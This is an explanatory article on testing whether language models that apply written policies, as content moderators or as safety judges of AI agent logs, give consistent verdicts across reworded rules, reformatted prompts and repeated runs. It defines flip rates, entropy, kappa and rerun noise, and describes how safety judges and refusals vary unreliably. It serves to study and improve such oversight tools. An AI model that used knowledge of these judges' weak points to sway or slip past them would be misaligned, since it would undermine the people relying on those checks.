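# Measuring whether AI models give consistent policy decisions on reworded and near-identical cases

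## What is compared when a model judges the same case twice

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can apply written rules to particular cases. An operator puts a written policy, called the rule text, into the prompt (the text that the model receives as input). The operator then adds a case, such as a post, a user's request or a log of an AI agent's actions, and asks whether it breaks the policy. The model returns a decision, called the verdict, such as allow or remove, safe or unsafe.

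*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the slower method that this one replaces, in which people labeled large numbers of posts according to written guidelines and engineers trained a classifier on the labels. With the policy in the prompt, an operator can change it by editing a sentence, but the verdicts then depend on the prompt's wording. One mislabeled post among thousands does little harm to a trained classifier because the other examples outweigh it, but a prompt has no large set of examples to offset a badly worded sentence. Consistency therefore matters, meaning both that the verdict stays the same when only wording or layout changes and that it changes when a relevant fact does.

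### Who relies on the verdicts

Content platforms are the obvious users of models that take a written policy. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that machine-learning classifiers are the first line of moderation on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, while people mostly review edge cases and appeals. Platforms do not yet widely let models that take a written policy work on their own, because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English, but such models are already available. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and labels text safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two freely downloadable models that classify messages by reasoning over whatever policy a developer supplies, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) followed with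 ready-made policies formatted as prompts for those models.

Benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing AI systems, also depend on such verdicts. To score how safely an AI agent behaves, researchers often give another model a policy and a record of the agent's actions, then treat that model's verdict as the truth. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that model rankings and deployment decisions then depend on these verdicts.

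Developers also train models on judgments made by models. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares two candidate answers and picks the one that better fits a principle drawn at random from a written list. These picks then guide the training of the final model. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that when one principle can yield different picks, the inconsistency passes into the training signal.

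### One rule, one post and five changes

Suppose a platform has the rule "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts," and a user writes, "Jumped off the 3-meter harbor wall at high tide today. You should all try it!" The case is borderline because the post urges others to copy the jump, but jumping three meters into deep water is an ordinary summer pastime. The platform's moderators agree to allow the post. A tester can vary five things to find out how steady a model's verdict is.

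| What the tester changes | In the example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same prompt goes to the model again | No |
| The wording of the rule | "Take down any post that encourages dangerous stunts." | No |
| The wording of the case | "Leapt from the 3-meter harbor wall today, at high tide. Everyone should give it a go!" | No |
| The layout of the prompt | The rule becomes a bullet point under a heading | No |
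| One fact in the case | "High tide" becomes "low tide" | Yes, from allow to remove |

Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on whether it alters something the rule makes relevant, not on how much text it replaces. The one edit that should change the verdict replaces a single word of the post, while the rewording, which should not change it, replaces five.

Sending the same prompt twice provides a baseline. If identical requests sometimes produce different verdicts on the harbor post, a tester cannot attribute every difference under a reworded rule to the rewording.

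Rewording a rule or a case tests consistency only if the meaning stays the same. An equivalent rewrite is a rewording that people have checked for unchanged meaning. Suppose a rule orders the removal of posts that encourage dangerous stunts. "Take down any post that shows dangerous stunts" would fail the check, because a news report about an accident shows a stunt without encouraging it. "Posts should avoid encouraging dangerous stunts" would also fail, because "should avoid" is weaker than an order to remove. Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare each policy with its rewrite on six points: the force of the obligation, the behavior covered, the exceptions, who has to justify themselves, the default verdict when the facts are uncertain, and how serious conduct must be before it counts. A rewrite qualified only if all three annotators found all six points unchanged. Of the rewrites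 meant to preserve the meaning, 97 percent qualified at the first attempt. The same annotators judged that 30 percent of the rewrites a model had generated to shift the meaning slightly also left all six points unchanged. The intention behind a rewrite is therefore a poor substitute for the check.

Rewording the post requires the same care. Replacing "You should all try it" with "I'd do it again" removes the encouragement, which is the reason the rule applies.

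Layout is the easiest thing to change without noticing. Palla and colleagues tried a moderation policy as plain text, with bullet points, with altered punctuation, and in the structured-data formats XML, YAML and JSON. These changes don't add or remove requirements, so they shouldn't affect the verdict. The prompt may also contain instructions besides the platform's policy. Neumann and colleagues describe stacks of instructions in which the model developer's take precedence over those of the businesses that build on the model. A tester has to keep as much of the stack fixed as possible.

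A fact-changed variant is a copy of the case with one fact altered, such as "high tide" changed to "low tide". The tester writes down the expected verdict before seeing the model's, because in borderline cases people can usually find a reason for a verdict they have already seen. The expected verdict may be the same as for the original. Changing "today" to "yesterday", for example, alters a fact the rule doesn't depend on, so the post should still stay up. The original post, its equivalent rewrites and its fact-changed variants together make up a case family.

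Without the mention of the tide, the post would read, "Jumped off the 3-meter harbor wall today. You should all try it!" Some moderators would allow this and others would remove it under the same rule. A case is unclear when informed people disagree on it like this, often because the rule text has several reasonable readings. He and colleagues give the example of "minimize harm," which may cover only physical harm or emotional and reputational harm as well; "dangerous" and "encourage" can also be read in more than one way. Researchers do not always use this definition to identify unclear cases. Weng and colleagues used a benchmark, ASSEBench, in which each record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and they called a record ambiguous when the labels differed. This method finds cases on which the two standards give different results, but people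 applying the same standard might agree on some of these and disagree on some that the method calls clear.

### Holding still and moving

A verdict should stay the same across equivalent rewrites and change when a relevant fact changes. A test that checks only whether the verdict stays the same can give a useless model a perfect score. For example, a model that always answers "allow" gives the same verdict for every rewording and layout in the harbor family, but it also allows the jump at low tide, onto rocks or mud, which the rule plainly forbids.

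A model that chooses between allow and remove by coin toss gives matching verdicts half the time when two versions of a post should get the same verdict. When the verdict should change from allow to remove, the model's verdicts differ half the time, but they change in the right direction in only a quarter of the pairs. A tester therefore has to record the direction of a change as well as whether one occurred.

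Researchers paired these two tests before they used language models as judges. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the pair from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where programmers check the relation between two outputs. An invariance test edits an input in a way that should not change the label, and a directional expectation test edits it so that the label should change in a stated way. Because both tests compare two predictions, they work on unlabeled inputs.

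Weng and colleagues applied the same idea to the rule text, holding the case fixed. They wrote a strict and a lenient version of one safety policy and gave both to five models. Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the model, and only one of the 516 changes went from safe to unsafe. The models were clearly not ignoring the policy, but the test was coarse. The strict version told the model to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version told it to lean toward "safe." Following an explicit instruction like that is easier than recognizing that a low tide makes a jump dangerous.

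### Consistency, accuracy and agreement between models

A consistency test compares a model's verdicts with one another, whereas an accuracy test compares them with an answer key. If a model removes the harbor post under every wording, its verdicts are perfectly consistent, even though all of them are wrong by the moderators' judgment.

Prompts that are equally accurate can also give different verdicts on the same cases. Palla and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini apply several versions of one policy to 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, each labeled by moderators. A version with altered punctuation was right 78.90 percent of the time and one with tighter phrasing 78.97 percent, a difference well within chance, yet the two disagreed on some requests. Based on accuracy alone, the share of requests with different verdicts could be anywhere from almost zero to about 42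 percent, because two prompts that are each wrong on about 21 percent of requests may be wrong on the same requests or on entirely separate ones. A platform that compared only the two averages would miss that the choice of version changed the verdict for some users.

Another advantage of consistency is that testers can measure it without an agreed verdict. The harbor post without a tide has no agreed verdict, so accuracy is undefined for it, but a tester can still check whether the model treats two wordings of the post alike.

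Agreement between models doesn't measure how consistent any single model is. Weng and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same verdict on identical cases between 63 and 88 percent of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models agreed on 76 percent of 29 tasks, though they were choosing the better of two answers rather than applying a policy. One model might read "dangerous" as "likely to cause serious injury" and another as "carries any real risk." Each could then give the same verdict through a hundred rewordings of a post, while the two disagreed about every post that carried a real risk but was unlikely to cause serious injury. For a platform that runs one model, that model's own consistency determines whether it treats two users alike. Agreement between models becomes important when the platform replaces its model, because the same policy may then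 produce different verdicts.

### How a prompt becomes a verdict

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Suppose that after the stunt rule and the harbor post, "allow" has a probability of 0.55 and "remove" 0.45. The model would then answer "remove" in about 45 of every 100 identical requests.

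A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so every request about the harbor post should return "allow." *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this setting as deterministic only in theory.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces the gap between theory and practice to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore shift the probabilities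 behind a verdict very slightly, which is enough to change which token is most likely when two are almost tied.

The laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City." After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the same job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

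Repeated runs can produce different text but the same verdict, and when a model answers in one word, a rounding difference can change the verdict only at that word. But many current models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that in such models, tiny rounding differences in the early tokens can grow into different chains of reasoning, which then affect accuracy. Weng and colleagues sent the prompt with the original policy three times for each case at temperature zero, and some of the repeated verdicts disagreed for each of their five models.

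Perfect reproducibility would remove only this part of the problem. A reworded rule is a different input and produces different probabilities. If the new wording lowers the probability of "allow" for the harbor post from 0.55 to 0.48, a fully deterministic system will always allow the post under the old wording and always remove it under the new one.

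## How decision variance is measured

Suppose a tester writes the rule about dangerous stunts in four equivalent wordings and asks a model to judge ten posts under each. Seven posts receive the same verdict under every wording. The verdicts split three to one on two posts and two to two on the last. Researchers summarize results like these with several formulas, some of which share the name "flip rate" even though they give different numbers for the same 40 verdicts.

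### Flips, unanimity and entropy

The pairwise flip rate is the share of compared pairs of inputs that receive different verdicts. If *a* of the *m* verdicts on a post are "allow" and *r* are "remove", then *a* × *r* of the pairs differ, out of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs in total:

flip rate of a case = (*a* × *r*) ÷ (*m*(*m* − 1)/2)

Each post has four wordings, which make six pairs. A three-to-one split in decisions gives 3 differing pairs, and a two-to-two split gives 4. Two of the ten posts split three-to-one and one split two-to-two, so 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 of the 60 pairs differ, a flip rate of 16.7 percent.

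Some testers compare each rewrite only with the original wording, as Weng and colleagues did. That leaves three pairs per post, and the result depends on which wording is the original. If the original agrees with the majority in both three-to-one splits, 4 of 30 pairs differ (13.3 percent). If it disagrees with the other three wordings both times, 8 of 30 differ (26.7 percent). Comparing all pairs removes this dependence, but comparing with the original better suits an operator who is about to replace the current wording.

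A simpler summary is the share of cases with unanimous verdicts, here 7 of 10, or 70 percent. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which tests whether models can judge trustworthiness, reports the remaining share as an "inconsistency rate", which would be 30 percent here. *PromptResponse* (2026) describes work in which Atil and colleagues calculated agreement across runs for both the raw text and the answer that a program extracts from it. Only the rate for extracted answers measures whether verdicts are consistent.

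Yagubyan uses "flip rate" to mean the share of verdicts on a case that differ from the most common one. This rate is 25 percent for each post whose verdicts split three to one and 50 percent for the post that split two to two, and it averages 10 percent over all ten posts. A tester could therefore truthfully report a "flip rate" of 10, 16.7 or 30 percent for the same model, depending on the definition.

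Entropy measures how evenly the verdicts on a case are spread. If *p*ⱼ is the share of verdict *j* on the case, then

entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ

A post with unanimous verdicts has an entropy of 0 bits, a three-to-one split has 0.81 bits and a two-to-two split has 1 bit. The mean over the ten posts is 0.26 bits. If the model had a third option, such as sending the post to a moderator, the maximum would rise from 1 bit to 1.58. He and colleagues average entropy over many scenarios to measure how far a panel of interpreters disagrees about a rule. The formula is the same whether the verdicts come from different models, different wordings or repeated runs, so an entropy value means little until the tester states what varied. The value also depends on the base of the logarithm, and 0.26 in base 2 becomes 0.18 with natural logarithms.

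| Posts | Split of the 4 verdicts | Differing pairs out of 6 | Share of verdicts outside the majority | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 to 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 3 | 25% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 2 to 2 | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| Mean of all 10 | | 1 (16.7%) | 10% | 0.26 |

The number of verdicts per case affects all of these measures except the pairwise flip rate. If a model decides every post by coin toss, its pairwise flip rate averages 50 percent whether the tester collects two verdicts per post or 200. The share of unanimous posts averages 12.5 percent with four verdicts and practically zero with 20. The share of verdicts outside the majority averages 31 percent with four verdicts and climbs toward 50 percent with more. Entropy averages 0.78 bits with four verdicts, although the true value is 1 bit. A study with five verdicts per case is therefore hard to compare with one that has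 50, except on pairwise flips.

A single flip rate also doesn't show whether a model changes its verdict occasionally on many cases or often on a few. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of models that act as judges, calculates the flip rate by multiplying the share of cases on which the verdict ever changes by the flip rate within those cases. For the ten posts, this is 30 percent × 55.6 percent = 16.7 percent. When the study sent identical inputs repeatedly, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13 to 0.24 percent of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5 to 10 percent, a difference of about 40 to 1. Within the cases where the verdict ever changed, the judges had similar flip rates of 34 to 40 percent, so almost all of the difference came from how many such cases each judge had.

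### Why a lean toward one verdict lowers the flip rate

Suppose a model returns "remove" for a post with probability *p*, independently each time. Two verdicts can differ in two ways. The first can be "remove" and the second "allow", with probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the first can be "allow" and the second "remove", with probability (1 − *p*)*p*. Adding them gives

probability that two verdicts differ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

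If a model choosing between two decisions picks one of them with probability *p*, two independent runs on the same case disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 50 percent, and falls to 18 percent at *p* = 0.9 and about 2 percent at *p* = 0.99.

A model that ignores what posts say and removes half of them at random has a flip rate of 50 percent. If it instead removes nine in ten at random, its flip rate falls to 18 percent, but it is no better at judging posts. On fact-changed variants, where the right response is to allow the original and remove the variant, it gets only 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent of pairs right, down from 25 percent. An operator could produce the same apparent improvement by adding "when in doubt, remove" to the rule text. Anyone who claims that a new prompt makes verdicts more consistent therefore has to report the share of "remove"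 verdicts before and after, along with the results on fact-changed variants.

### Rerun noise and the excess flip rate

Some of the 16.7 percent may have nothing to do with wording. To find out, the tester sends the prompt with wording A four times for each post. Suppose nine posts get the same verdict every time and one splits three to one. Then 3 of 60 pairs of identical prompts differ, and rerun noise is 5 percent. The excess flip rate is what remains after subtraction:

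excess flip rate = flip rate under rewriting − rerun noise = 16.7% − 5% = 11.7 percentage points

Subtracting the rate at which a model's verdicts differ on identical prompts can reverse the order of two models. In the main experiment by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict under about 8 percent of equivalent rewrites and Claude Haiku 4.5 under about 4 percent. But GPT-5.4-mini also gave different verdicts on 6.8 percent of pairs of identical prompts, against 0.7 percent for Haiku. The excess flip rate was 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for Haiku, so GPT-5.4-mini responded less to the rewording even though it changed its verdict more often.

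The repeat runs belong in the same session as the rewrites, with the same policy and cases, because a noise figure from another study can't be substituted. Claude Haiku 4.5 had rerun noise of 0.7 percent under one safety policy and 7.6 percent under another, on partly different cases. Gemini 3 Flash's noise under the original policy rose from 1.1 percent to 4.8 percent when Weng and colleagues measured it again later, and they note that providers may have updated the models in between. Greater capability doesn't remove the noise either, since repeat decisions from OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol differed on 6.3 percent of pairs at temperature zero.

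Even a well-measured excess flip rate can miss a real effect. Let *p* be the probability of "remove" under the original wording and *q* the probability under the rewrite. The two verdicts differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Subtracting the original's rerun noise, 2*p*(1 − *p*), leaves

excess = (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)

Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of "remove" under the original wording and the rewrite. Subtracting only the original's rerun noise from the flip rate gives zero whenever *p* = 0.5, however far the rewrite moves *q*. The result is negative when the rewrite pushes a verdict further toward the side it already favored. For example, if a rewrite raises the probability of "remove" from 0.6 to 0.9, the flip rate is 42 percent and the original's rerun noise is 48 percent. The excess is therefore −6 points, even though the post's chance of staying up has fallen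 from 40 percent to 10 percent. Rerunning both wordings and subtracting the average of their noise rates fixes this. The difference is then exactly (*p* − *q*)², which is 9 points here and is zero only if the two wordings give the same probability.

On one benchmark, Weng and colleagues found an excess flip rate of −2.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. They attribute it to high rerun noise on that benchmark's short, formulaic records. Rewrites that made the verdicts firmer would have the same effect, as would the researchers' use of the majority of three runs as the reference verdict, because a majority is steadier than the single runs they use to calculate the noise. They set negative values to zero before including the excess flip rate in a combined measure, the Policy Invariance Score.

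### Rerun noise in refusals

A model also decides a case when it refuses a harmful request, though the standard usually comes from its training instead of a rule text. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistent such refusals are. Four small, freely downloadable models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) each answered 876 harmful requests under 20 sampling settings, which combined four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds. Changing the seed gives new random draws from the same probabilities. Another model labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings.

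Larsen calls this a flip rate, but it counts every request on which at least one of 20 labels differed, so it corresponds to the 30 percent in the ten-post example, not the 16.7 percent. It also combines changes of seed with changes of temperature. A request that a model always refuses at temperature 0 and always answers at temperature 1 counts as mixed, although an operator who keeps the temperature fixed would never see the label change. With the temperature fixed and only the seed varying, the average share of requests with mixed labels was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. Only these figures measure rerun noise, and they aren't directly comparable with the 18 to 28 percent because they use five runs per request instead of 20, which gives a label fewer chances to change.

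Most safety tests run each prompt once. To estimate the error this causes, Larsen repeatedly drew one of Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses to each request and compared its label with the most common label of all 20. The two agreed 92.5 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1 percent with three runs and 97.8 percent with ten. These figures mix temperatures. Within a single temperature, one run matched the majority of five seeds 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. The real error is probably somewhat larger, because the single run is also counted in the majority. "Error" here means a departure from the model's usual response, which may itself be wrong.

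Labels were less stable for requests that the models answered more often, and Larsen concludes that the models are less consistent on borderline requests. The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) predicts at least part of this pattern. The models refused most requests, so those they answered more often usually had a refusal probability closer to one half, where labels differ most often.

The model that assigned the labels caused some of the mixed labels. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 returned identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, but the labeling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1, it gave mixed labels to only 1 of 643 such requests. At that temperature, 81 Qwen 2.5 requests had mixed labels, so the labeling model, which ran at its default temperature of 1, caused at least 9 of the 81. The share of requests with mixed labels also depends on the number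 of possible labels. In one set of results, it was 24.9 percent with three possible labels, 17.8 percent when partial answers counted as compliance, and 11.4 percent when they counted as refusals.

Yagubyan's average flip rate of 13.6 percent also needs careful interpretation. Two OpenAI models picked the better of two answers 50 times per task, and the flip rate is the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one. The order of the answers varied at random between runs and significantly affected the choice on 24 of the 29 tasks, so some of the flips reflect a change in the input. The average also describes few of the tasks. The median was 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, while eight tasks per model had flip rates above 20 percent. One task reached 56 percent, which exceeds the 50 percent maximum for two possible verdicts because the models could also declare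 a tie.

### Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1

Researchers who study agreement between human annotators often correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Both of the common coefficients have the form

(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed share of agreeing pairs, which equals 1 minus the pairwise flip rate, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ only in *P*ₑ. Fleiss' kappa uses the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. If a fraction *p* of all verdicts are "remove", that is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For Gwet's AC1, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) gives the formula Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) ÷ (*k* − 1) for *k* possible verdicts, which comes to 2*p*(1 − *p*) when there are two. With two verdicts, both coefficients therefore reduce to simple functions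 of the flip rate:

kappa = 1 − flip rate ÷ 2*p*(1 − *p*)

AC1 = 1 − flip rate ÷ (1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*))

Kappa compares the observed flip rate with the flip rate of a model that removes the same share of posts at random.

The ten posts show how much the coefficients depend on the mix of cases. Suppose the majority decision is "allow" in both three-to-one splits. In one version of the data, all seven unanimous posts receive "allow". In the other, three of the seven receive "allow" and four receive "remove".

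| | Seven unanimous "allow" | Three "allow", four "remove" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "allow" among 40 verdicts | 90% | 50% |
| Pairwise flip rate | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The same posts split in the same way in both versions, and only the verdict on four undisputed posts differs. A tester using only kappa would call the model almost random in one version and fairly reliable in the other.

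Statisticians call the low kappa a paradox and disagree about how to handle it. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's chance term uses all the ratings, as though all of them were guesses. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the subjects are much alike. Their reply fits the example, because kappa reflects how much of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between posts, and there is little such variation when nearly every post is harmless.

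Many researchers with lopsided labels use AC1. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which compares labels from a model with labels from people, reports AC1 as its main coefficient and kappa only for completeness, because most labels were "false". *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that some recent studies with extreme imbalance report both. But AC1 can be just as misleading in the other direction. A model that allowed nine posts in ten at random would have an expected flip rate of 18 percent and a kappa of 0, but its AC1 would be 0.78. The 0.80 in the table is barely higher. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is never observed, but is derived from an assumption about how annotators would assign labels if they had no shared judgment. Vach and Gerke, whom the paper cites, stress that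 replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated.

For tests of rewording, the flip rate and the share of each verdict give the same information as a coefficient such as kappa and are easier to read. A tester who also wants a coefficient can choose cases so that about half should be removed, which brings the two coefficients close together. Weng and colleagues reported how many of their equivalent rewrites the annotators accepted, but left out kappa because nearly all of the rewrites passed.

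### Performance spread across formats

When cases have agreed answers, researchers can also compare accuracy across formats. The performance spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The FormatSpread procedure estimates this spread from a sample of plausible formats. Weng and colleagues mention earlier work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

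Prompts can be equally accurate and still disagree, so a spread of zero does not mean that the verdicts are consistent. Suppose moderators agree that all ten posts should stay up, so that the four "remove" verdicts in the mostly "allow" version of the example are errors. If each wording produces one error, every wording is 90 percent accurate and the spread is zero, but three of the ten posts could be removed or kept depending on the wording. If wording D produces three of the errors and wording C produces the other, accuracy ranges from 100 percent under A and B to 70 percent under D, and the spread is 30 points. The pairwise flip rate is 16.7 percent in both cases.

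The spread also grows as a tester tries more formats, because each new format can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it. On a small test set, equally good formats will get different scores by chance. Like accuracy, the spread is undefined for unclear cases, where an operator might worry most about wording.

### Answers without a readable verdict

A program has to extract the verdict from the model's text, which can fail if the model returns a broken data structure or discusses the post at length without deciding. The simplest treatment is to drop such answers, as Larsen did. His program looked for the first appearance of "refuse", "partial" or "comply" in the labeling model's output and excluded a response if it found none. This happened in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases, too few to matter. Searching for the first matching word can also produce wrong labels,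 since "The model did not refuse" would count as a refusal.

When a model often fails to give a readable answer, the result can depend on how researchers count those failures. Gemini 3 Flash returned malformed answers for 55 of the 300 cases that Weng and colleagues gave it, even with up to two retries. Among the other 245 cases, 153 of 735 comparisons with a rewritten policy had no readable verdict on the rewrite. The researchers reported an excess flip rate of 7.6 points with those comparisons dropped and 26.6 points with each one counted as a flip.

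Reporting a range is the right approach, and its lowest value comes from counting pairs with a failed answer as matches. Suppose one of the 40 answers in the ten-post example is unreadable, and the other three answers on that post agree. Three of the post's six pairs then lack a result. Counting them as matches gives a flip rate of 10/60 = 16.7 percent, dropping them gives 10/57 = 17.5 percent, and counting them as flips gives 13/60 = 21.7 percent. One bad answer in 40 produces a range of 5 points because it affects three comparisons. The tester should treat failures in the repeat runs the same way, or subtracting rerun noise will mix changed verdicts with formatting errors.

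An operator can often do better by scoring each unreadable answer as the action its live system would take, such as leaving the post up or sending it to a moderator. The flip rate then describes what happens to users' posts.

### Intervals from whole case families

A flip rate from ten posts is an estimate, and a tester needs to report its uncertainty. The 60 pairs are not independent observations, because the six pairs for each post come from only four verdicts. In a three-to-one split, the one dissenting verdict produces all three differing pairs. All ten differing pairs in the example come from three posts.

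The usual way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap. A program draws ten posts at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw, so some posts can appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the flip rate of the new set, repeats the process thousands of times (Weng and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions) and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Each draw has to take a whole case family, with all of its verdicts.

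For the ten posts, resampling whole families gives an interval from 0 to 33 percent. The lower end is zero because 2.8 percent of the random sets contain none of the three split posts. Resampling the 60 pairs as if they were independent gives 8 to 27 percent, which is much too narrow and wrongly rules out a perfectly consistent model. For the excess flip rate, the program should subtract each family's own rerun noise before it resamples, since posts whose decisions change under rewording often get different decisions on repeat runs too.

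Resampling families accounts for the choice of posts but not for the choice of wordings. If the same four versions of the stunt rule apply to every post, the interval describes how those four versions would perform on new posts, and a fifth version could give different results. Weng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by generating new policy rewrites for every case, so resampling the cases also resampled the wordings. Adding posts narrows the interval more reliably than adding wordings, because a tester with forty versions of the rule would still have only ten posts.

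## Three explanations of a changed verdict

An excess flip rate shows that verdicts change with the wording, but not why. Suppose a model allows the harbor post under "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts" and removes it under "Take down any post that encourages dangerous stunts." The model may have made an error by responding to an irrelevant difference. The test may be faulty, in which case the change would disappear under better measurement. Or the rule may not settle the case, so either verdict is reasonable. The explanation an operator accepts affects whether they look for a better model or rewrite the rule.

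### The model made an error

Weng and colleagues treat a model that judges safety as a measuring instrument. Its verdict should depend only on what the agent did and what the policy requires. An equivalent rewrite changes neither, so a model whose verdict changes with the rewrite is faulty even if it is right on average, like a thermometer whose reading depends on the color of its case.

If two prompts mean the same thing and produce opposite verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. In one case, an agent correctly refused a plainly illegal request, yet the judge called its conduct unsafe in every repeat run. The verdict changed to safe when the policy listed its exceptions first, although no exception applied. The original wording seems to have caused the mistake, and the changed verdict exposed it. However, this argument assumes that every case has one correct verdict, which people who blame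 unclear rules for changed verdicts deny.

Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, argue from the position of the person whose post is removed. They trained the same classifier repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and got models that were about equally accurate but often disagreed about individual posts. They compare this to a judge who flips a coin. Their legal standard is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which permits restrictions on expression only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for purposes such as public order. A random verdict follows no rule, and nobody can detect the randomness by examining one model alone. They object to the randomness itself, even when the verdict happens to be legally correct, and a correct verdict for someone else doesn't make up for it.

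Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty mainly binds states, and they studied random seeds, not rewording. But like the choice of a seed, an operator's choice between "remove" and "take down" can determine whether the harbor post stays up, even though nobody makes that choice with the post in mind. Gomez and colleagues concede that clear and explainable differences between decisions would not violate due process, although they would still object if the differences affected some social groups more than others.

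### The test was at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Developers train models on tasks phrased in many ways, so it would be surprising if a paraphrase greatly reduced their accuracy. Crude scoring is a simpler explanation. For example, a program that accepts only "B" marks a correct answer wrong if the model writes out the text of option B instead. If a new prompt elicits the longer form, measured accuracy falls even though the model has chosen the same option.

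The same thing can happen with the harbor post. The model might answer "remove" under one wording and "This post should come down" under another. A program that looks for "remove" and treats everything else as "allow" would record a change of verdict that never happened. When Hua and colleagues used a language model to compare the meaning of each response with the correct answer, most of the variation in accuracy disappeared.

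Their evidence supports a narrower claim than "models give consistent verdicts", because they measured whether answers to benchmark questions were correct, not how models apply policies. Human annotators who checked a sample of the answers found that correctness changed with the prompt on 27 percent of the questions. The remedy also relies on a model as judge, the kind of judge that Weng and colleagues question, though comparing two answers is easier than deciding whether a stunt is dangerous.

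Besides bad parsing, a test can go wrong because rerun noise looks like an effect of wording, or because a weak model misrepresents how better models behave. Weng and colleagues accept much of this. They cite Hua and colleagues, subtract rerun noise and base their main claim on rewrites that people have checked. The remaining dispute is whether those rewrites are equivalent.

Their own examples leave room for doubt about whether the rewrites preserve the original meaning. One policy clause reads, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." A rewrite of the kind they count as equivalent prohibits "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." But a home address may be private without being confidential, and an employer may authorize a disclosure to which the person concerned never consented. Another rewrite states that sharing is acceptable once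 proper authorization has been verified. The original makes authorization necessary, but this rewrite can be read as making it sufficient. If an agent shares authorized data to help with a fraud, the rest of the policy can still prohibit this under the original clause, while the rewrite seems to permit it. Courts often presume that a change of terms within a statute signals a change of meaning, so a model that responds to such differences may be reading more closely than the annotators did.

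Weng and colleagues reply that the order of clauses doesn't imply priority and that a judge should apply the whole policy. They also repeated their analysis without the rewrites that moved exceptions. Depending on the model, 15 to 34 percent of the remaining flips were still on clear cases under equivalent rewrites.

The evidence on weak models is mixed. In the main test by Weng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips overall, but they still count it as fragile, partly because 31 percent of its flips occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. That percentage is a share of all flips, including those from rerun noise, and noise alone could account for them in a model with no overall excess.

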